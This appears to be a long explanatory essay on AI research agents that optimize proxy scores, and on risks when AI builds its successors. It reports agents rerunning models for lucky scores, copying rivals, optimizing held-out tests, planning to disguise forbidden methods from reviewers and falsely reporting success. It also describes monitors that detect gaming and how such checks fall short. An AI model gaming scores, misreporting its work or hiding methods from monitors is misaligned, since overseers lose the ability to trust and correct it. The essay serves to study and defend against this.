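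Epoch then tested newer models that had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of that method without disclosing it. Owen and Bye attribute most of the score to memorization. Because the test was meant to measure whether AI can invent something, memorization is another way to raise the score without the quality being measured. Even so, no model matched the human result, not even Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper, so carrying out a known idea was evidently difficult too.

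Agents can also produce poor research without a numerical target to game. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computation. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Recurring problems included uncreative responses to flaws in the research design and trouble backing out of dead ends. The reruns in InnovationEval may have had a similar cause, since both agents turned to them after struggling to make progress.

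### Alignment training that held up on new tests

Agents much like those in the weak-to-strong study did far better in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave them ten kinds of bad behavior to reduce, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each behavior, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to develop ways to train a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

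Three to five benchmarks measured each behavior. If $s_b$ is the trained model's score on benchmark $b$, $s_b^0$ is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score, the agents maximized

$$S = \left(\prod_{b=1}^{n} \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}\right)^{1/n}$$

Each fraction is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. The formula takes the geometric mean of these fractions, which a single weak result lowers sharply. A method that achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 62% but a geometric mean of 34%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero.

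The team hid one benchmark for each behavior from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the model trained with the top leaderboard method scored better than the untrained model. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The team also used Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents conversations meant to provoke the behavior and rates the worst response. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every behavior and length of conversation.

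Petri scores also tended to improve as the benchmark scores rose. In DARTS, by contrast, the designs got worse while the search's own score was still improving.

The agents also outscored human experts, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on general ability. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

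In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This result is less reliable than the main ones because the agent was optimizing the Petri score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

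### Why the score and the quality stayed together

Using several benchmarks seems to have been the most important safeguard, and it is the only one the August study reports testing directly. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, their gains didn't generalize. Exploiting a quirk of one benchmark can raise that score, but it is unlikely to raise all four, because they measure the behavior in different ways. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised harmful requests in three ways. The geometric mean of the scores kept the agents from offsetting a failure on one benchmark with a large gain on another.

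In the weak-to-strong study, the agents submitted predictions for particular test examples, so they could work on the answers one by one. In August they instead submitted a trained model, and a separate program tested it on examples they never saw. They could affect the result only by changing the model's behavior, or by trying again and hoping for a better score.

Before each training run, the agent also had to write a short paper describing its method. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data and for help from stronger models, and another checked that the paper matched the code. Any later change to the code required new approval. These rules prevented an agent from choosing its explanation after seeing the result, which was possible in InnovationEval. The team doesn't report a comparison without the monitors, so it is unknown how much these rules contributed. The agents also ran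 on a newer model than those in the weak-to-strong study, so the design may not account for the whole difference.

Some of the hidden tests were more similar to the optimized ones than others. For prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in material it reads, the hidden benchmark had a different format and used agents with tools. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark consisted of other games from a collection the agents had already optimized against. The Petri audits are better evidence for power seeking because they share no scenarios with any benchmark.

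The check on general ability rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of three ability tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a model could drop roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell under all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them, which is close to the largest drop the check allowed. This loss may be an unavoidable result of training against bad behavior. But the score gave no credit for preserving more ability than the check required, so losing ten points put a method at no disadvantage.

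A different kind of quality check worked for agents that write benchmarks. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study led by Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to create research tasks that other agents would find hard. Scoring the tasks only by how badly those agents did would have rewarded impossible tasks, so a language model also judged whether the tasks were correct, feasible and useful. In one run, the fifth version was the hardest so far for Muse Spark 1.1, one of the models attempting the tasks, which averaged 47.4 out of 100. Selecting on the score alone would have made that version the basis for later ones, but it failed the feasibility check, so the agent went back to the third version. By the eighth version, the agent had lowered Muse Spark's average to 43.5 with tasks that passed every check.

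### Searching the logs for gaming

When a task's design doesn't prevent gaming, people have to look for it in the logs. Arcadia Impact, which does alignment research, has examined the logs of its own automated runs. A typical run has four to six Claude agents, lasts about 16 hours and produces around two hundred scored submissions. During a run, the team copies an agent's conversation, asks the copy what it is working on, and has another model rate how well the agent's aims match what the researcher wanted.

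In one of these runs, the agents were teaching a model new combinations of concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher thought the work had gone well. The check-ins showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public test and was optimizing the held-out score directly. A third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates after deciding that differences in the score were mostly noise. These behaviors did not ruin the run, but they were not visible in the rising score.

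On a different task, the researcher's impression was wrong in the other direction. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and a language model graded the result. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed, because the agents were resubmitting it to try to get a higher grade by chance. Attempts to steer them back to research had little effect while their original instructions were still to maximize the score. The team repeated the task with a different model and saw much the same behavior. The researcher had dismissed that repeat entirely, but the check-ins showed that agents had sometimes collected real data.

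In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents were looking for a way to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. Their official score reached its maximum almost immediately. Since they could no longer raise it, they devised harder tests and improved their methods against those. The same thing happened in a repeat run. Two runs of one task are weak evidence, but they suggest that pressure to keep raising a score causes some of the gaming, since the gaming faded once the score could go no higher.

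Check-ins rely on an agent's account of itself, which may be wrong or deliberately misleading. Li and colleagues tested a more direct approach, in which a language model reads the full record of a run and looks for commands that gamed the score. Their benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 runs on 13 machine-learning tasks. In 41 of them, the agent gamed the score on its own. For the other 128, a language model inserted gaming commands into the record of a real run and changed the later output to match.

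These records have a median of more than a million characters and 264 commands, but a median of one gaming command. Many gaming commands look like ordinary steps unless the reader understands the task and how it is scored.

The team rated the detectors by precision (the share of flagged commands that really were gaming) and recall (the share of gaming commands they flagged). For each run, it combined the two as

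$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a run has one gaming command and a detector flags it along with one innocent command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and $F_1$ is 67%. The table shows percentages averaged over all 169 runs for five of the eight models tested. Each column is averaged separately, so the $F_1$ column can't be calculated from the other two.

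| Detector | $F_1$ | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.5 | 65.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0 | 68.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.5 | 54.6 | 58.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3 | 33.0 | 37.4 |

These detectors may do better at flagging suspicious runs than at finding the exact command, which is harder. But HackBench can't be used to measure their false alarm rate, because every run in it contains gaming. It may also make detection look easier than it is, because the team found the 41 natural cases by first having GPT-5.6 Sol screen the records, which left out any gaming that Sol missed.

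Monitoring has fallen short in practice too. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours and one GPU to train a language model for a particular benchmark. The rules forbid training on test data or substituting another model, and a language model checks for violations. An agent caught breaking the rules gets only the untrained model's score. Li and colleagues report that the organizers still had to audit the leaderboard again after agents built training data around test items and submitted models that were already trained.

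The evaluation group METR had agents work on a public contest to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible. Some agents stopped training as soon as the model reached the target, or froze parts of the network shortly before. These techniques save time but depend on the exact target. Li and colleagues report that METR needed the contest's maintainer to separate such brittle gains from legitimate ones.

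### How often agents game a score, and whether they know it

Case reports can't give a base rate, because teams write up the runs that surprised them and nobody knows how many unremarkable runs went unreported. The August study avoids that problem by searching the records of all 1,601 methods that its agents proposed. It confirmed gaming in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The 2.4% includes only the cases that the monitor found. If the monitor missed half of all cases, the true rate would be close to 5%.

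The rate of gaming also varies widely with the task. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three small prediction tasks, each with an optional shortcut that raises the score on a public test but fails on hidden data. Two language models judged every run and on average classified 57.1% as gaming. The rates were 82.5% and 72.5% on two of the tasks and 16.3% on the third, where the labels were random and no honest method could beat 50% accuracy.

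Half of the runs included an explicit warning against such shortcuts. The next table gives the share of runs judged as gaming, in percent.

| Agent's model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
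| All | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The warning lowered the average by about six points, and most of the drop came from GPT-5.4. Kimi's low rate is misleading because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Among the runs where it recorded some, the rate was 46.8%.

In Li and colleagues' early trials, by contrast, agents rarely gamed the score when the instructions forbade it, which is partly why the team had to insert most of the cases in HackBench. These trials used different models and longer tasks, and nobody had planted a shortcut in the data. A rate of 57% on tasks built around a trap is therefore weak evidence about ordinary research, and a low rate on one set of tasks doesn't carry over to another. The figures also go out of date quickly. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a December report that the newest models from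 OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

It is easier to establish that an agent's score was inflated than whether the agent cheated or was confused. On InnovationEval, Owen and Bye found that both agents had recognized that the reruns would falsely raise their scores, but Owen and Bye leave open whether the behavior was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. An agent can state a fact at one point in a long run and fail to act on it later.

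In the runs that both BaitBench judges classified as gaming, six of the seven agents usually named the shortcut or questioned the method, but DeepSeek V4 Pro often presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. It may have recognized the problem and gone ahead anyway, or it may not have identified any problem with a technique that raised the score it was told to raise.

The August logs contain stronger evidence of intent. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases, the agent reran the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Because the score rewards luck, this could be seen as following the task literally. But in eight cases, the agent planned to disguise a forbidden method so that the reviewer would approve it. Confusion about the rules doesn't explain these cases well, because the agent had to know the method was forbidden to plan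 to hide it.

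## What the search failures imply for AI that designs its successors

The agents in these case reports mostly worked on small models and test problems, where a false result did little damage. AI companies now also use agents to build the models that will replace the ones those agents run on. If one of these agents games a proxy, the resulting flaw may end up in the next model and in every agent that runs on it.

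### How much of AI development AI now does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

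Some of that judgment may shift to AI too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that used difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI speeds up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of many benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR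 includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, although AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than double the research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more with a simple model in which better algorithms come from research labor $L$ and computation for experiments $C$:

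$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

Algorithms are only one source of better models, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. With $C$ unchanged, that requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold. If people still reviewed all of this work without AI's help, they would have about a tenth as much time for each result.

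These figures are also proxies, and benchmark scores can be a poor guide to useful work. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that scored highest on its benchmark index.

### An argument in four premises

The failure of DARTS suggests an argument about AI that builds AI:

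1. A successor's real quality takes too much time and computation to measure while the builder is still designing it.
2. The builder therefore optimizes a proxy.
3. The search reaches designs for which nobody has compared the proxy with real quality.
4. The proxy can't reveal when the two diverge.

All four were true of DARTS, which ended up with cells that random sampling would almost never have produced, while its validation error still looked good. Each is only partly true of AI that builds AI.

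Some kinds of quality are harder to measure than others. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that capabilities research has a tight feedback loop, in which researchers train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Running code, for example, is a fairly direct test of whether it works. A direct test of a model's conduct would mean putting the model where it could do serious harm and watching what it does, which more computation wouldn't make acceptable. Developers instead rely on proxies such as honesty tests, simulated temptations and measurements of the network's internal activity.

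Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In one benchmark described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. A saturated benchmark can't distinguish a better successor from a worse one.

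Even when people review an automated builder's work, the builder can still optimize a proxy, because reviewers' approval is itself a proxy for quality. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents on this approval concentrates their errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's work contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If training eliminates as many errors of each type as reviewers caught, 5 obvious and 80 subtle errors remain. The work is better than before, but 94% of its errors are now subtle. At the same catch rates, reviewers would find about 24% of the remaining errors, compared with 58% before training.

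The claim that the search reaches untested designs is the weakest of the four for current agents, because they don't seem to search very far. In Epoch's invention test, they fell back on rerunning nearly identical methods. An agent that recombines familiar training methods stays among designs whose scores developers have often compared with results. But a familiar method can still produce an unfamiliar model. If a successor is more capable than any earlier model, people haven't checked their tests on a model that capable. According to Bowkis and colleagues, people can so far test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than humans.

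The premise that the proxy can't reveal the divergence is nearly true by definition, but only of the number that the builder optimizes. A second measurement with different errors can reveal it. Zela and colleagues, for example, used retrained accuracy to see DARTS move away from the best of 81 designs. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on what else people measure, which makes it the easiest of the four to address.

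Even if all four premises hold, it follows only that a poor successor could go unnoticed. That outcome becomes likely when the proxy overrates some feature and the builder can keep adding it, as DARTS did with skip connections. Nobody has identified a comparable feature for the training of frontier models. The closest candidates are features that persuade a reviewer or an automated grader without improving the work.

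### Where agents differ from DARTS

DARTS only followed gradients through a blend of operations, so it could not detect that its designs were bad. An agent can read training logs, retrain a design from scratch or run an ablation, which removes one component to see whether the result changes. One short training run would have shown that a cell made only of skip connections was bad. Agents also usually test finished programs instead of blends, so they avoid the accuracy lost when a blend is cut down to one design.

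These abilities help only if the agent uses them and reports what it finds. In Epoch's invention test, neither agent made clear in its write-up that its gains came from reruns. Training can also make an agent's written reasoning less informative, for example by penalizing the agent for discussing shortcuts but not for taking them.

In other ways, AI that builds AI is in a worse position than DARTS. Training the final DARTS network for CIFAR-10 took a day and a half on one GPU, so almost any research group could check a published cell. A frontier model takes far more computation to train, and few organizations could repeat the run even if they knew how. A developer may also be reluctant to discard such an expensive model over an ambiguous test result.

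A flaw in a successor may also be much harder to see. The worst DARTS cells plainly failed at their task, but a language model could do well on every test and still mislead its users in situations the tests don't cover.

A language model might also respond to being tested, which a cell can't do. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model under test sees the filename, its good behavior is no longer good evidence that it doesn't scheme. This can happen without the agent intending it, and a human reviewer might not think to check for it.

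### Correlated errors in safety research

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the research meant to make their successors safe. Agent N and its human colleagues study how to align Agent N+1, then estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the work on Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues assume that Agent N isn't scheming, but argue that the safety assessment could still be badly wrong.

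Some individual results could be wrong in ways that reviewers miss. Less obviously, every result could be sound within its stated limits while the overall conclusion is far too confident, because the results share an assumption. In the paper's example, ten research papers each provide evidence against scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings.

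A calculation with invented numbers shows how much less. Suppose scheming starts out as likely as not, and each paper's favorable result is half as likely if Agent N+1 is scheming. Ten independent papers reduce the odds of scheming to 1 in $2^{10}$, so the probability is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers come out favorable equally often whether or not the agent is scheming. The probability becomes

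$$\frac{0.9 \times 2^{-10} + 0.1}{1 + 0.9 \times 2^{-10} + 0.1} \approx 0.092$$

That is about 9%, more than 90 times the first estimate. Agents could quickly produce ten more papers based on the same theory, but those papers would barely change the figure, because what remains is almost entirely the chance that the theory is false.

People share assumptions too, and whole fields have gone wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents because many copies share the same weights, training data and training process. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors, but here people might discover the error only by deploying a misaligned model.

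People who know that AI-generated research is unreliable and give it less weight can still become overconfident if they discount each paper separately, because that doesn't protect against an assumption that all the papers share. Suppose a reader treats each favorable result as only 1.5 times as likely without scheming as with it, instead of twice as likely. Ten papers then reduce the probability of scheming to 1.7%, still far below 9%, and twenty reduce it to 0.03%. To avoid this, the reader has to limit the weight of the whole group. Millions of AI-generated papers might then persuade the reader only as much as thousands of human ones would, and the main harm might be slower progress rather than false confidence.

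Engineers who verify physical systems such as autonomous vehicles offer another reply. They can measure which relevant situations a set of tests has covered and whether the system behaved acceptably in them, so this part of a safety assessment needs less subjective judgment than the paper suggests. Measuring coverage would help find gaps in testing, but it wouldn't show that an honesty test measures honesty, or how far two studies depend on the same theory.

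Some people hope agents will take on the more ambitious task of developing a new theory of alignment, instead of collecting evidence about the next model. If a computer could check the theory's proofs, their correctness would no longer depend on a reviewer's impression. People would still have to judge whether the theory's assumptions describe the actual model, and that judgment is just as hard to check.

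No experiment has tested this argument so far, though the paper cites evidence that agents make the individual errors it describes. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models are out of date, and people can still catch many such errors easily. Nobody has yet measured how correlated the errors are in a real safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on forecasts of related events, where the right way to combine the evidence eventually becomes clear.

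### Whether errors compound over generations

The Decoder quotes a warning from Anthropic that rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them." Whether this happens depends on how many errors each generation passes on and how many it adds. In the simplest model,

$$E_{n+1} = rE_n + d$$

where $E_n$ is the amount of error in generation $n$, $d$ is the new error that each generation adds, and $r$ is the fraction of existing error that reaches the next generation. If $d = 1$ and half of the error carries over, the total levels off at 2. If 90% carries over, it levels off at 10. If errors grow by a tenth at each step, so that $r = 1.1$, the total reaches about 16 after ten generations and keeps growing.

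A model's errors can carry over to its successor when it generates training data, writes code that later teams keep using, or designs the tests that the successor has to pass. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about the tests. Today people define most of the measures that agents optimize, such as the performance gap recovered in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. Once agents also define the measures, a hidden flaw in one affects all later research that optimizes it.

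There is little direct evidence on whether flaws accumulate across generations of frontier models, since none of the case reports follows a flaw through several generations. The closest is the August experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, but it covered only one step. Errors do accumulate within single runs. For example, agents in the weak-to-strong study built new models on lucky results.

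People still take part in every generation, so they have a chance to catch errors before they carry over. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. More capable models may also be better at finding flaws that earlier ones missed, which would reduce $r$ over time. The size of this benefit again depends on how correlated the models' errors are, since a successor trained on similar data in a similar way may miss the same flaws as the model it checks.

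The time available for review may shrink. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, though it is uncertain whether the recent trend it assumes will continue. If generations do follow one another more quickly, a flaw that takes a year to discover will have passed through more of them.

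### Practical measures and what they cost

The experience with DARTS supports judging a final design by actually training it. Briefly retraining four cells increased the search's computation by about a quarter and sometimes made up for a bad search. A company building a frontier model can't train four full-size successors and keep the best, so the full training run can serve only as a final test. That test matters only if the company is willing to discard the model, which means writing off the training run and delaying the release.

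Tests at intermediate sizes can catch some problems earlier. If the training data grows in proportion to the model, the computation grows with the square of the model's size, so a model one tenth as large takes about 1% of the full computation. A developer could compare ten training methods at that size using a tenth of the final run's computation. Such tests are worthwhile because the best alignment methods from Anthropic's agents carried over to somewhat larger models, but one weak-to-strong method brought no clear improvement at production scale. But smaller models can't reveal problems that appear only at full capability, and the most serious problems may be of that kind.

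The builder should never see the test that decides whether its work is good enough. Keeping the questions secret is not sufficient, because a test also becomes less reliable when people use it to choose among many models. Suppose 20 equally good models each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and a developer tests them on 300 hidden questions. If their errors are independent, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points, and the highest-scoring model will on average appear more than 5 points better than it is. A developer therefore has to use a hidden test rarely and replace it after a few decisions, and good replacements take expert time to write.

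Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to trust the result. Outside evaluators with access to internal data can help, and Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations. But evaluation takes time. METR's assessment required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. If progress was twice as fast as before, Anthropic's models improved as much in those weeks as they once did in five months.

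Using several proxies helps only if they fail in different ways. Averaging 13 training-free scores didn't help on NAS-Bench-201, because many of them shared errors. The same could happen if a developer asked five copies of one model to review its successor. Reviewers built on another company's model, human specialists and measurements of a network's internal activity are less likely to miss the same flaws, but they take more money and time and may require sharing confidential information. The proxies also need to cover abilities people don't want to lose. In the August alignment study, every winning method made the models worse at following detailed instructions, an ability the score didn't reward.

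A developer also needs a stopping signal that the builder doesn't optimize. Zela and colleagues used rising curvature as that signal for DARTS. For a language model, developers could run an independent audit of conduct, never use its results for training, and pause if benchmark scores rise while audit results get worse. Any such rule will sometimes stop a good run, as the curvature rule would have in some modified searches. If developers adjust the training after each alarm until the alarm goes away, they are optimizing the stopping signal too.

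Measurements near a threshold are open to dispute. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company's private estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The data were too uncertain to show whether the true figure was above or below two. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A stopping rule should therefore specify in advance how much uncertainty is acceptable, and someone outside the team building the model should apply it.

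People can test the whole process by deliberately adding flaws. Zela and colleagues did this to DARTS with the noise operation. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise for safety research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with agents' help. The share of errors the second team misses is a direct estimate of how often review fails, but it is probably too low, because the first team can plant only the kinds of error it or its agent thinks of.
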